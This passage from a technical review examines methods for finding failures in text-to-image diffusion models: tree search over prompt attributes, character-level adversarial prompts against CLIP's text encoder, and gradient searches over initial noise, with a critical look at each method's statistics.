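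The program avoids most of the testing by pruning the tree. If the model can't draw a dog, the program doesn't test "jumping dog" or "jumping brown dog". For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this left 4.2% of the third layer to test. Pruning also keeps the reported failures simple, because every error slice consists of parts that passed by themselves.

Pruning assumes that adding an attribute never makes a prompt easier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge rare exceptions, such as "a red strawberry", which may be easier than "a strawberry". Their scoring method creates another exception. If the judge recognises an object in 76% of pictures, the object fails, but adding an attribute that the model always draws correctly would raise the combined score to 88%, which passes. The program never tests that combination. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the simplest failure, but not all pruned nodes are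 failures.

A learned prioritiser speeds up the search further by choosing which nodes to test first. It is a small network that predicts a node's success rate from T5 vectors for the entity and its attributes. The program retrains it after every 10,000 nodes. The predictions work because failures cluster. For example, a model that can't draw a person making one large movement often can't draw other large movements either.

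In the third layer for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prioritiser found 10,000 error slices after testing about 12,500 nodes. Since 44.0% of the nodes in this layer fail, testing them in random order would have taken about 22,700 tests. The advantage disappears if the tester wants to find every failure, because the search then has to test every node.

### Why the better model has more failures

Chen and colleagues ran the full search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that generates a picture in one step.

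| Layer | SD 1.5: error slices / nodes tested | Share | SDXL Turbo: error slices / nodes tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity alone | 162 / 758 | 21% | 91 / 758 | 12% |
| One attribute | 113,418 / 134,816 | 84% | 108,111 / 150,170 | 72% |
| Two attributes | 133,850 / 303,893 | 44% | 331,740 / 889,487 | 37% |
| Total | 247,430 / 439,467 | 56% | 439,942 / 1,040,415 | 42% |

SDXL Turbo has far more error slices in total than Stable Diffusion 1.5, although it fails less often in every layer. It passed about 42,000 combinations of an entity and one attribute, roughly twice as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. The third layer combines attributes that have already passed, so doubling the number of passes can more than double the number of new combinations. SDXL Turbo had nearly three times as many new combinations, and therefore many more chances to fail. The first layer gives the most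 direct comparison because both models had to draw the same 758 entities.

By the third layer, the program had already removed the combinations with attributes that the model couldn't draw, so the lower failure rate there doesn't mean that two attributes are easier to draw than one.

Some of the failing prompts are very simple. SDXL Turbo often fails to draw a recognisable screwdriver, and it draws a round cake when asked for an oval one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has trouble with badminton and a person bending down. Chen and colleagues also report individual failures on the newer FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and they compare failures with how often the terms occur in training data.

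### How far to trust the counts

The search can count more failures than the model has separate faults. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 can't show a certain action, the search may count a failure for every person and animal that it combines with that action.

The judge also makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that its answers matched people's on 96% of entities. For attributes, the paper gives 84% in one place and 86% in another. If the judge errs at the same rate on correct pictures, a perfect generator would score about 85% on attribute questions, not far above the pass mark.

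The full score also includes the question about the entity, which raises a perfect generator's score to about 90% with one attribute and 88% with two. If the judge's errors were random and equally common for all attributes, a perfect generator would fail a one-attribute node less than 1% of the time. Such errors can't explain why 84% of these nodes fail on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The judge's errors are more worrying when they consistently affect the same attribute. If its verdicts matched people's on only 60% of pictures for some attribute, a perfect generator would score about 78% and would usually fail. This could happen with temperature, one of the attribute categories, because a picture often can't show whether something is warm. Each attribute occurs in about 300 of the one-attribute nodes tested for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a single attribute that the judge can't detect could create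 hundreds of false error slices. The human check used five pictures per attribute, too few to identify which attributes have this problem.

Chance adds errors in both directions. With an entity alone, each picture gives one answer, and a node with a true success rate of 85% will fall below 80% in about 16% of tests:

$$P(X \le 19) \approx 0.16, \qquad X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(25,\, 0.85)$$

An entity with a true success rate of 75% should fail, but it will pass about 38% of the time. With one attribute there are 50 answers, and if they were all independent, the chance of passing would fall to about 12%.

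Chen and colleagues argue that 25 pictures are enough because generating more changes the success rate by less than 0.6 percentage points on average. But a single node's rate can be off by much more than that. For an entity with a true success rate of 85%, the standard error with 25 pictures is about seven points. A mistake in the first layer also affects later ones, because wrongly marking one entity as a failure removes more than 200 combinations from the second layer.

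On the other hand, the pass mark allows many attribute errors. If the judge always recognises the entity, a node with one attribute fails only when more than 40% of the answers about that attribute are wrong. A node with two attributes, one of them always right, still passes when the other is wrong in up to 60% of pictures. So the search misses many moderate failures, even if some of the failures it reports are false.

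The counts are good evidence that both models have trouble with many simple combinations and that SDXL Turbo has less trouble, but the exact totals depend on the judge and the threshold. To estimate how many error slices are genuine, a tester could draw a few hundred at random, generate new images for each and have people judge them.

### A few characters and the text encoder

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, leave out the image generator until the search is over. They add five characters to a prompt $x$ to make a new prompt $x'$ whose CLIP vector is as different as possible:

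$$\min_{x'} \cos\big(\tau(x), \tau(x')\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is CLIP's text encoder. "Query-free" means the search never runs the image generator. One example prompt is "A snake and a young man C63RR".

Three methods were tried for choosing the characters. A greedy search selects those that lower the similarity most. A genetic search mutates a population of 20 candidates over 50 generations. The third uses gradients, but only from the text encoder.

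To test the results, they generated ten images for each of 20 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to score how well the images matched the text. Adding five random characters barely lowered the average score, from 0.277 to 0.271. The greedy search lowered it to 0.255 and the gradient method to 0.226. The genetic search lowered it most, to 0.203, without using gradients.

Zhuang and colleagues didn't have people check the pictures, but this CLIP score is more trustworthy than one that guides a search over pictures. The program chose the characters before generating any pictures, so it couldn't select pictures that CLIP misjudges.

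They also tried to remove only part of a scene, such as the young man. ChatGPT wrote ten sentences ending in "and a young man", and the program compared their vectors with those of the same sentences without the phrase. It kept the positions where all ten differences had the same sign, then searched for characters that changed the vector at those positions. With the genetic search, the match between the picture and the part to be removed fell from 0.229 to 0.186, a smaller drop than in the general attack.

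*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same objective but allows changes inside the prompt. It begins with a genetic search that alters three characters. Each mutation either changes an altered character again or restores it and alters a different one, so there are always three changes. One resulting prompt has "bic)cle" in place of "bicycle".

The method then adds three more characters with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique well known from game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a partial ending. The program follows the most promising branch, adds a character, then fills the remaining places at random several times and measures the similarity of each result. It uses these scores to decide where to search next, and keeps the best ending it has found, including those from random trials.

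Xia and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ATM's short and long prompts. Lower CLIP scores mean a worse match between picture and text.

| Method | Text similarity, short prompts | CLIP score, short prompts | CLIP score, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged prompt | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.318 |
| Query-free attack, genetic | 0.600 | 0.257 | 0.318 |
| ATM | 0.522 | 0.269 | 0.331 |
| CAHS, tree search alone | 0.622 | 0.259 | 0.323 |
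| CAHS, three altered characters alone | 0.234 | 0.163 | 0.256 |
| CAHS, altered characters and "###" | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.257 |
| CAHS, complete | 0.185 | 0.149 | 0.253 |

The tree search contributes very little. Altering three characters accounts for most of the drop in CLIP score, and adding "###" to every prompt works almost as well as searching for the best ending. On short prompts, the complete method shifts the overall set of pictures much more than altering three characters alone, but adding "###" produces most of that shift.

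The comparison with earlier methods is also unfair. In a short prompt, altering three characters can destroy the object's name, which is the only informative word. ATM has to keep that word, and the query-free attack leaves the whole prompt intact, so CAHS-Attack may outperform them simply because it can damage the noun.

Du and colleagues counted most of ATM's attacks on long prompts as successes, but here ATM's average CLIP score on long prompts is slightly higher than that of unchanged prompts. If the score compares the pictures with the original prompts, most of ATM's pictures must still match them fairly well. That would support the suspicion that a single misclassified picture was enough for an attack to count as a success.

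Small spelling changes can also make a prompt describe a different picture. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found that an unrestricted search changed "bear" to "beer" and "stop sign" to "shop sign", and that the model drew the new objects correctly. They don't count these as failures, and they forbid changes that create a new English word. Even with this rule, "grass" became "grads", because "grads" wasn't in their dictionary.

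Abad Rocamora and colleagues also retrained CLIP's text encoder so that a sentence with a changed character kept nearly the same vector as the original. When a search altered one or more characters in a caption, SDXL's pictures matched the original caption better with the retrained encoder than with the standard one. This is evidence that the damage from these typos passes through the encoder, but it doesn't extend to natural prompts such as "A photo of a cat tracking bears".

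### Choosing a method

The table compares the prompt searches described so far. "Generator" means the image generator, and the costs are for the search itself.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Readability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Weights of generator and text encoder | Up to 100 gradient steps per added word | Mostly natural sentences | A prompt and its failure rate |
| ATM | Weights of generator and text encoder | Gradient steps through the generator | Real words, sometimes odd | Edited prompts with a misclassified picture |
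| DPO-Diff | Weights, or pictures only for its evolutionary version | Gradient steps, pictures or both | Synonyms in the original sentence | A reworded prompt that fails |
| Zhang and colleagues' token search | CLIP weights | Gradient steps through the text encoder | English tokens after a natural sentence | A prompt that produces a chosen object |
| Maus and colleagues' search | Pictures only | Up to 10,000 prompts per search | Often gibberish | A prefix that produces a chosen object |
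| MULTIMON | Text encoder's vectors | Comparing all pairs of sentences | Natural sentences | Types of failure with examples |
| FailureAtlas | Pictures only | About 11 million pictures for SD 1.5 | Simple template sentences | A map of failing combinations |
| Query-free attack | Text encoder | About 1,000 encoder runs for the genetic version | Natural sentence and five stray characters | A damaged prompt |
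| CAHS-Attack | Text encoder | Many encoder runs | Misspelled, with stray characters | A damaged prompt |

Xia and colleagues describe CAHS-Attack as a black-box method because it uses no gradients. It still needs the text encoder, so a tester who doesn't know which encoder a closed model uses could only run the search on CLIP and hope that the resulting prompts also fail on the closed model.

No study has run all these methods on one model with the same budget and human judges, so their success rates can't be used to rank them. The choice depends more on what the tester wants to learn. FailureAtlas can show that a model has trouble with oval cakes, but its vocabulary and templates exclude most sentences with two objects. MULTIMON can find reversed roles, but only if its collection contains suitable sentences and the text encoder fails to distinguish them. SAGE can find an unexpected failure,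 such as the cat tracking bears, and measure how often that prompt fails. However, it needs the model's weights and doesn't identify the wider group of prompts that share the failure.

A tester could also combine the methods by using MULTIMON to suggest types of failure, generating 100 pictures for each of the most promising prompts and having people judge them. This would provide the kind of failure rate for closed models that SAGE reports for open ones, using a small fraction of the resources needed for FailureAtlas's full search.

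## How can a search find initial noise that makes an ordinary prompt fail?

A model can fail even on a prompt as plain as "A photo of a cat" if it starts from the wrong noise. To find such noise, SAGE keeps the prompt $p$ fixed, draws an ordinary noise array $z$ and searches for a change $d$ that makes the picture fail:

$$\min_{d}\; S\big(G(p, z + d)\big), \qquad -1 \le d_i \le 1$$

$S$ is again the classifiers' summed probability for the key object. For a 512 × 512-pixel picture, Stable Diffusion's noise array has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and the search can change all of them.

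A tester could try one seed after another, but this is a slow way to find rare failures. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 pictures, the tester needs about 30,000 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A gradient could shorten the search considerably, but it is hard to compute.

### Why plain gradient descent struggles

Unlike the text vectors, the initial noise enters the generator only once, at the start, so its gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Let $z_t$ be the half-denoised picture with $t$ steps left, and let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives for the step that turns $z_t$ into $z_{t-1}$. The gradient is then a product over all $T$ steps:

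$$\nabla_d S = J_T^\top J_{T-1}^\top \cdots J_1^\top \,\nabla_{z_0} S$$

To calculate this product, a program normally has to store the internal results of every step. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) estimates that storing them for 50 steps of a leading model would take nearly a terabyte of memory.

The gradient may also shrink on the way back. If every step reduced it by 20%, only about 0.001% would be left after 50 steps. Liu and colleagues report this problem, known as a vanishing gradient, and designed SAGE's noise search to avoid it. Wallace and colleagues passed gradients back through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and report the opposite. They needed a much smaller scaling factor than for a method with a one-step gradient (0.1 instead of 30), which they attribute partly to gradients that grew as they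 passed repeatedly through the network. The two teams used different models and samplers, and neither reports the sizes of its gradients, so both may be right.

A small gradient shouldn't matter much here, because SAGE uses only the gradient's sign, as does the usual form of projected gradient descent, the standard attack from classifier research. The sign is lost only when rounding turns a value into zero. Liu and colleagues ran projected gradient descent with 16-bit numbers so that it would fit on an 80 GB graphics card, and this format rounds anything much smaller than 0.00000006 to zero. Some of the vanishing gradients may therefore come from the number format rather than the diffusion model.

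### SAGE's shortcut

SAGE gives the gradient a shorter route by temporarily connecting $d$ to a point late in the denoising process:

1. Set every number in $d$ to zero.
2. Start denoising from $z + d$.
3. With 20 steps left, replace the half-denoised picture $z_t$ with $z_t^* = 0.9\,z_t + 0.1\,d$.
4. Finish the picture and compute $S$.
5. Pass the gradient back through the last 20 steps, to the point where $d$ entered.
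6. Move each number in $d$ by a signed-gradient step of up to 0.05, and keep it between -1 and 1.
7. Repeat from the second step, up to 500 times in all.
8. Remove the connection and generate the final picture from $z + d$ alone.

This gradient is an approximation. If $g$ is the gradient at the half-denoised picture, the exact gradient at the start would be $J^\top g$, where $J$ combines the derivatives of all the earlier steps. SAGE uses $0.1\,g$ instead, and the factor of 0.1 has no effect because the program then keeps only the sign of each number. The shortcut assumes that raising a number in the initial noise has roughly the same effect as raising the number in the same position 20 steps before the end. This is not guaranteed, but it is plausible because each part of the array corresponds to the same part of the picture throughout the process, and some of the initial noise survives until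 late in it.

A later paper, *You Only Look One Step* (2025), also uses a gradient shortcut and argues that passing the gradient through the whole sampling process is often unnecessary. But Wallace and colleagues show that estimating the finished picture from a single denoising step is inaccurate when the input is still very noisy, so the estimate's gradient can point the wrong way. SAGE avoids this error because it runs all the remaining steps before scoring the picture.

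If the temporary connection changed the pictures noticeably, the program would be searching for failures in an altered model. Liu and colleagues compared 256,000 pairs of pictures made with and without the connection. The classifier's top category differed in 0.02% of pairs, or about 51, and the probability of the key object changed by 4.7% in relative terms. So $d$ causes failures almost entirely through the initial noise.

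This check doesn't show that the approximate gradient is accurate. It even makes the method's success a little surprising, because the program measures the direction of improvement at a point where $d$ has almost no effect, then uses it at the start, where the effect is large. The final pictures, which the model generates without the connection, are better evidence.

Liu and colleagues also moved the connection to different points, with 100 runs for each:

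| Steps left when $d$ enters | SSR(A) | SSR(H) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 71% |
| 5 | 100% | 69% |
| 10 | 100% | 74% |
| 20 | 100% | 76% |
| 30 | 100% | 75% |
| 40 | 86% | 78% |

They see a trade-off in how far back to take the gradient. A gradient from the last few steps tends to change the picture's style but keep the object's outline, which fools classifiers more than people. A gradient from further back fades, so more searches fail. The fall from 100% to 86% is too large to be chance. The trend in the last column is less certain, because each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points and the column spans only nine.

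Connecting $d$ with 40 steps left may be better than this trade-off suggests. If people checked only the failures that the classifiers had already flagged, 78 of 86 were genuine (91%) at 40 steps, compared with 76 of 100 at 20 steps. However, a longer route takes more memory and time, and the 20 steps that Liu and colleagues chose produced almost as many genuine failures.

### How often the search succeeds

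A failed picture matters little if its noise is too unusual to occur by chance, so Liu and colleagues also report how many of the successful noise arrays look like outliers. The last column of this table is the human success rate multiplied by the share of successes whose noise passed the outlier tests.

| Model | Search | SSR(A) | SSR(H) | Suspected outliers | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
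| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Projected gradient descent | 64.3% | 12.5% | 75.0% | 3.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 100.0% | 80.7% | 12.7% | 70.5% |
| DeepFloyd | Projected gradient descent | 59.8% | 11.3% | 72.4% | 3.1% |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 100.0% | 74.6% | 14.1% | 64.1% |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 100.0% | 88.9% | 8.6% | 81.3% |
| StyleGAN-XL | SAGE | 100.0% | 85.0% | 7.4% | 78.7% |

In 512 runs on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE found about 361 failures that people confirmed and whose noise passed the tests, while projected gradient descent found about 16. Lucky starting noise can't explain SAGE's total, because random noise rarely makes prompts this simple fail.

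The shortcut may not explain all of this large gap, because the baseline also used 16-bit numbers, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether it had the same limit on $d$ or the same number of iterations. The shortcut still reached 78% with the connection 40 steps from the end, so a long route alone doesn't make the search fail. Running the exact gradient at full precision, with the same step size and limits, would be a fairer test.

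Signed steps may also explain why the baseline's noise looks unusual. Every iteration changes nearly every number in the array, whether or not that helps. A search with a poor gradient needs more iterations, so its noise moves further from the original before the picture fails.

StyleGAN-XL generates a picture of a chosen category in a single pass, unlike a diffusion model, so it has no chain of denoising steps to shorten. The 85.0% result therefore shows that the classifiers and the signed steps can find failures in another kind of generator, but it isn't evidence for the shortcut.

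### Could a random-number generator have drawn this noise?

Liu and colleagues treat an array as a suspected outlier if it fails a Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether numbers could have come from a normal distribution. The test sorts the numbers and measures how well their spacing matches that expected from normal data. An array fails if its p-value is below 0.05. Data from a normal distribution with any mean and variance can pass, so Liu and colleagues check those separately, with thresholds of 0.05 for the mean and 1.05 for the variance.

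A test with a threshold of 0.05 rejects about 5% of ordinary arrays, so SAGE's outlier rates of 7.4% to 14.1% are less worrying than they look. On StyleGAN-XL, most rejections could be false alarms, though the test has less power there because the model's input has only 64 numbers.

Stable Diffusion's arrays may instead be too large for the test. The usual way to calculate its p-value, which Patrick Royston published in 1995, covers samples of up to 5,000 numbers, and these arrays have more than three times as many. The statistics program R doesn't accept samples of more than 5,000, and the Python library SciPy shows a warning that the p-value may be inaccurate. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this. Running the test on thousands of fresh random arrays would show how often it rejects ordinary noise.

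The separate checks on the mean and variance are loose enough that very improbable noise can pass both. In an array of 16,384 random numbers, the standard deviation is 0.008 for the mean and 0.011 for the variance. A mean of 0.05 is therefore more than six standard deviations from zero, and a variance of 1.05 would occur by chance only a few times in a million.

Even so, the variance check does limit how far SAGE can have moved the noise. If the changes are unrelated to the original numbers, then

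$$\mathrm{Var}(z + d) \approx 1 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2$$

Staying below 1.05 requires the root mean square of $d$ to be less than about 0.22, well below the permitted maximum of 1. The original and altered arrays are then at most about 29 apart, while two independent random arrays are typically about 181 apart. So unless the changes partly cancelled the original noise, the arrays that passed are much closer to their starting point than another seed would have been.

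The most serious weakness is that all three checks ignore where the numbers are in the array. If an ordinary noise array is sorted, with the lowest number in the top left corner and the highest in the bottom right, its mean, variance and Shapiro-Wilk result stay the same. But the array is now a smooth ramp, which a random-number generator would almost never produce, and the model would be unlikely to turn it into a normal picture. A gradient search could create a fainter pattern of this kind, because it can raise neighbouring numbers together.

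A better test would keep the numbers in place and compare neighbours. In random noise, the correlation between neighbouring numbers should be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.008. If $d$ were a smooth pattern just small enough to pass the variance check, it would raise that correlation to about 0.048, six standard deviations above zero. Liu and colleagues report no such test, so their claim that the noise is ordinary is plausible but unproven.

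### What typical noise looks like

Each number in an array of Gaussian noise is most likely to be near 0, so the array of all zeros has the highest probability density. But when an array has thousands of numbers, random draws lie far from that point, on a thin shell around it. An array's distance from zero is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and for 16,384 numbers this is almost always between 126 and 130.

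Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt "black duck" with an array of zeros as the initial noise, and the picture contained nothing recognisable. They then generated random values for a quarter of an array and repeated them four times to fill it, which also produced a poor picture. The repeated array would be about the right distance from zero and would usually pass Liu and colleagues' checks of the mean and variance, so those properties aren't enough to make noise typical.

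Tang and colleagues designed a broader test. They cut the array into $m$ short pieces $z_1, \dots, z_m$, each with $k$ numbers, and calculate two quantities:

$$M_1 = \Big\| \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i \Big\|, \qquad M_2 = \Big\| \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i z_i^\top - I \Big\|$$

For random noise, $M_1$ and $M_2$ should both be close to zero. $M_1$ grows if the average moves away from zero, and $M_2$ grows if the variance is wrong or if the numbers within a piece rise and fall together. Known inequalities give upper limits on the probability of values that large. Tang and colleagues advise against $k = 1$, which would test only the mean and variance, and use $k = 2$.

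This test easily detects the sorted array when neighbouring numbers are paired. The two numbers in each pair are almost equal, so $M_2$ is about 1, and by the inequality the probability is below $10^{-280}$.

But Tang and colleagues also shuffle the array at random 100 times and keep the lowest probability. They argue that this makes the test more robust, since shuffled Gaussian noise is still Gaussian noise. However, if all 100 shuffles are fully random, they erase any pattern in the order of the numbers. The sorted array would then get the same result, on average, as an ordinary one with the same numbers, so the test would miss such patterns just as Shapiro-Wilk does. Tang and colleagues do report a low probability for the repeated noise, perhaps because their program also tests the original order or because repeated values make the averages less stable. Including the unshuffled array in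 every test would remove the doubt.

Even a perfect test would show only that an array looks like a random draw, not how often random draws fail. If one seed in a billion produced a broken image of a cat, that seed's noise could still be typical in every measurable way. A user is also extremely unlikely to encounter the exact array that a search finds. A 64-bit seed can select at most about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ arrays, a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The finding therefore matters in practice only if many other arrays cause the same failure.

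### Searching for better pictures

Most researchers who search the initial noise want better pictures, so they try to raise a score instead of lowering it to find failures. Both kinds of search have the same difficulties with memory, unusual noise and unreliable scorers.

Wallace and colleagues solved the memory problem without approximating the gradient. Their method, DOODL, uses a sampler that keeps two copies of the half-denoised picture and updates each from the other. Every step is exactly reversible, so the program can reconstruct the intermediate results when it computes the gradient instead of storing them. After each update, DOODL rescales the noise to its original length, which keeps it on the thin shell but does not prevent patterns within the array.

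On a set of unusual prompts, people judged that DOODL's pictures matched the text 11.3% more often than Stable Diffusion's and 6% more often than those from a one-step gradient method. In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues aimed for the lowest aesthetic score as well as the highest. Aiming for the lowest, which made photographs less attractive, is close to a search for failures. They also note that DOODL warps objects more often than the one-step method, even when the aim is a better picture.

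Tang and colleagues save memory in a simpler way. Their method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), stores only some of the internal results and recalculates the rest as needed. This reduces memory use to about 15 GB for Stable Diffusion 1.5, though a search takes minutes per picture. DNO also uses a sampler that adds fresh noise at each of its 50 steps, and it optimises all of that noise along with the initial array. Optimising this extra noise makes the score rise faster, but it also means that DNO's results don't carry over directly to SAGE, which changes only the initial noise.

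DNO shows how the noise can become less typical as a score improves. Tang and colleagues gave the model the prompt "black duck" and rewarded it for bright pixels. After 50 steps, the duck was white. Their test had already put the noise's probability near zero after about 20 steps, when the duck looked more blue than black. To prevent this, they add a penalty for improbable noise:

$$\max_z\; r\big(G(p, z)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\Pi}\big[\log p_1(\Pi z) + \log p_2(\Pi z)\big]$$

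Here $r$ is the score, $\Pi$ is a random shuffle, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probability limits for the mean and covariance, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. In tests with 1,000 seeds, the penalty slowed the search slightly but kept the pictures much closer to the prompt, as measured by CLIP and a second automatic scorer. The penalty works even though it ignores positions, presumably because making a whole picture brighter shifts the overall distribution of the noise.

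A similar penalty could make SAGE's results more convincing. Liu and colleagues search first and test for outliers afterwards. Penalising both unusual values and correlated neighbours would restrict the search to plausible arrays from the start.

*MIRA* (2025), another method for improving pictures, argues that penalties on the noise are fundamentally insufficient because two similar noise arrays can lead to very different distributions of pictures, so it constrains the pictures instead. That is sensible for someone who wants good pictures, but a tester should constrain the noise and not the pictures, since a tiny change to ordinary noise that ruins the picture is the kind of failure worth finding.

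### Choosing among random seeds

A search can also improve pictures without gradients. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to do this. Random search generates pictures from many independent noise arrays and keeps the one with the best score. Zero-order search starts from one array, tries a few others at a fixed distance from it, moves to the best and repeats. Search over paths adds new noise to half-denoised pictures and continues with the most promising ones.

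The test used FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight model, and 200 varied prompts. These results are from random search, with enough computation to try 96 candidates per prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model not used in the search, gave each picture an overall rating out of 100.

| Scorer that chose the picture | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
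| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Choosing initial noise by aesthetic score lowers the CLIP score, and vice versa. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, because the search exploits the bias of its scorer, or verifier. On a separate set of prompts about colours, shapes and relations, choosing by aesthetic score cut the score for correct textures from 0.63 to 0.58, while choosing by ImageReward, a scorer trained on people's preferences, raised it to 0.74.

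The damage in the first table is mild. The CLIP score falls by 0.02, and Gemini's rating rises for every scorer. Combining all three scorers gives the highest rating, which supports SAGE's use of several classifiers. However, one automatic rater and 200 pictures per method are weak evidence for differences of a point or two.

Ma and colleagues expected searches that stay close to their starting noise to exploit the scorer less. On small models trained on ImageNet, these searches did lose less variety than random search. On FLUX.1-dev, staying close made little difference. When the aesthetic score guided the search, the CLIP score was 0.69 with random search, 0.69 with zero-order search and 0.70 with search over paths.

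*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that pictures found this way could serve as adversarial examples against the scorer, and suggests using them to train a more robust scorer. SAGE's false failures could be useful for this too.

It isn't clear how much gradients help in finding noise that produces a better picture. Tang and colleagues' gradient-based method reached an average aesthetic score of 7.20 in three minutes, while choosing the best of many random pictures reached 6.53 in ten minutes. But Ma and colleagues found no significant advantage for exact gradients over zero-order search on ImageNet. Gradients may also raise the aesthetic score by exploiting the scorer without producing pictures that people would prefer.

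A gradient search normally needs gradients from the scorer as well as the generator, but a method by Tang and colleagues needs only the scorer's scores. Their program makes several small random changes to the noise and records how each one alters the picture and its score. It uses these records to estimate which changes to the picture would raise the score, then uses the generator's gradient to adjust the noise accordingly. A tester could therefore use a vision-language model that returns only a number as the scorer, as long as the generator's weights are public.

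Random seeds have a clear advantage for failure testing because every noise array is a random draw, so the tester doesn't have to prove that the noise is ordinary. The share of seeds that fail also directly estimates the failure rate. The method works on closed models, but it takes many pictures to find a rare failure.

SAGE uses up to 500 pictures per run on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and about 70% of runs produce a valid failure, so each valid failure takes at most about 710 pictures. If the prompt fails more often than once in 710 pictures, trying random seeds takes fewer. Random sampling also needs less computation per picture because it doesn't compute gradients. SAGE becomes worthwhile when failures are much rarer.

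Faster scoring would make trying random seeds more practical. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, built a scorer that uses the generator's internal values, so the program doesn't have to turn every candidate into a finished picture and encode it again. It cut the combined time for generating and scoring by 63.3% compared with a standard vision-language judge. They designed it for models that generate a picture in a single step. A gradient passes through only one denoising step in those models, so a noise search would not need SAGE's shortcut.

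## What do the failing noise samples show about the model?

Liu and colleagues used SAGE to search the noise behind plain prompts and found two kinds of failing picture. Some are so distorted that people can't tell what they show. Others look like ordinary photographs but show only the scenery that goes with the object in the prompt. Users mainly need to know how often random noise produces the same failures.

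### Distorted pictures

When Liu and colleagues kept the noise behind a distorted picture and changed the prompt, the new pictures were distorted too. The original wording therefore can't be the only cause. They then checked whether the noise was an isolated accident by growing a box around it, a method they had developed for PoseExaminer, a system that tests programs for estimating human poses:

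1. Start at the failing array $z^*$, with a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for each number, both equal to $z^*_i$.
2. Gradually move the two limits of each number apart.
3. Stop when the noise becomes an outlier or the model no longer fails.

They report that any sample from inside the finished box gives a similar distorted picture, but don't say how many they tried. If 100 random samples from a box all failed, they could be 95% confident that at least 97% of the samples in that box fail.

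Some of the distortion may come from the classifiers that guide the search. When Liu and colleagues gave the search a target category, it found pictures that people couldn't interpret but that both a standard and a robust classifier confidently assigned to that category. One had black spots on a white texture, like a Dalmatian's coat. The generator did fail, since the pictures are broken, but a search guided by other classifiers might have found pictures distorted in other ways.

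### Why random noise may never land in the box

Any box with some width has a probability above zero. Liu and colleagues argue from this that noise in their boxes can come up with "meaningful probability". But the probability may be far too small to matter. The numbers in a noise array are independent, so the probability that a random array falls inside the box is

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(\Phi(u_i) - \Phi(l_i)\big)$$

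where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single normal random number is below $x$. If the limits for every number allow a share $q$ of its possible draws, then $P = q^n$. For Stable Diffusion's 16,384 numbers, this gives:

| Share of draws allowed for each number | Example of limits | Probability of the whole box |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | -3.89 to 3.89 | 19% |
| 99.9% | -3.29 to 3.29 | 1 in 13 million |
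| 99% | -2.58 to 2.58 | $3 \times 10^{-72}$ |
| 50% | -0.67 to 0.67 | $10^{-4932}$ |

In the third row, the limits exclude only one draw in a hundred for each number, but the chance that all 16,384 numbers stay within them is essentially zero. Almost certainly, no 64-bit seed gives noise in that box. These probabilities fall as the array grows. With SDXL's 65,536 numbers, the one in the second row would be about $3 \times 10^{-29}$.

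Liu and colleagues don't report the limits of their boxes, so readers can't calculate each box's probability. Many separate boxes could also add up to a noticeable failure rate. Liu and colleagues say random noise can produce distorted pictures, but don't say how often.

### Backgrounds without the object

They did count how often random noise produced background-only pictures. They generated 5,000 pictures for each of five fragile categories: umbrella, basketball, car, unicycle and alp. The table gives the share that failed and the results of SAGE's search for the same kind of failure.

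| | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search success rate, SSR(A) | 32.0% | 41.5% | 96.5% |
| Normalised size of failing region | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.060 |
| Failures with random noise | 2.7% | 9.2% | 50.5% |

This is the best evidence that noise-dependent failures matter in practice. A user who asks Stable Diffusion 1.5 for one of these objects will get an unrelated picture about one time in eleven. With 25,000 pictures per model, the sampling error on the 2.7% is only about 0.2 percentage points. However, Liu and colleagues don't say whether people or classifiers judged these pictures, and classifiers would add some false failures.

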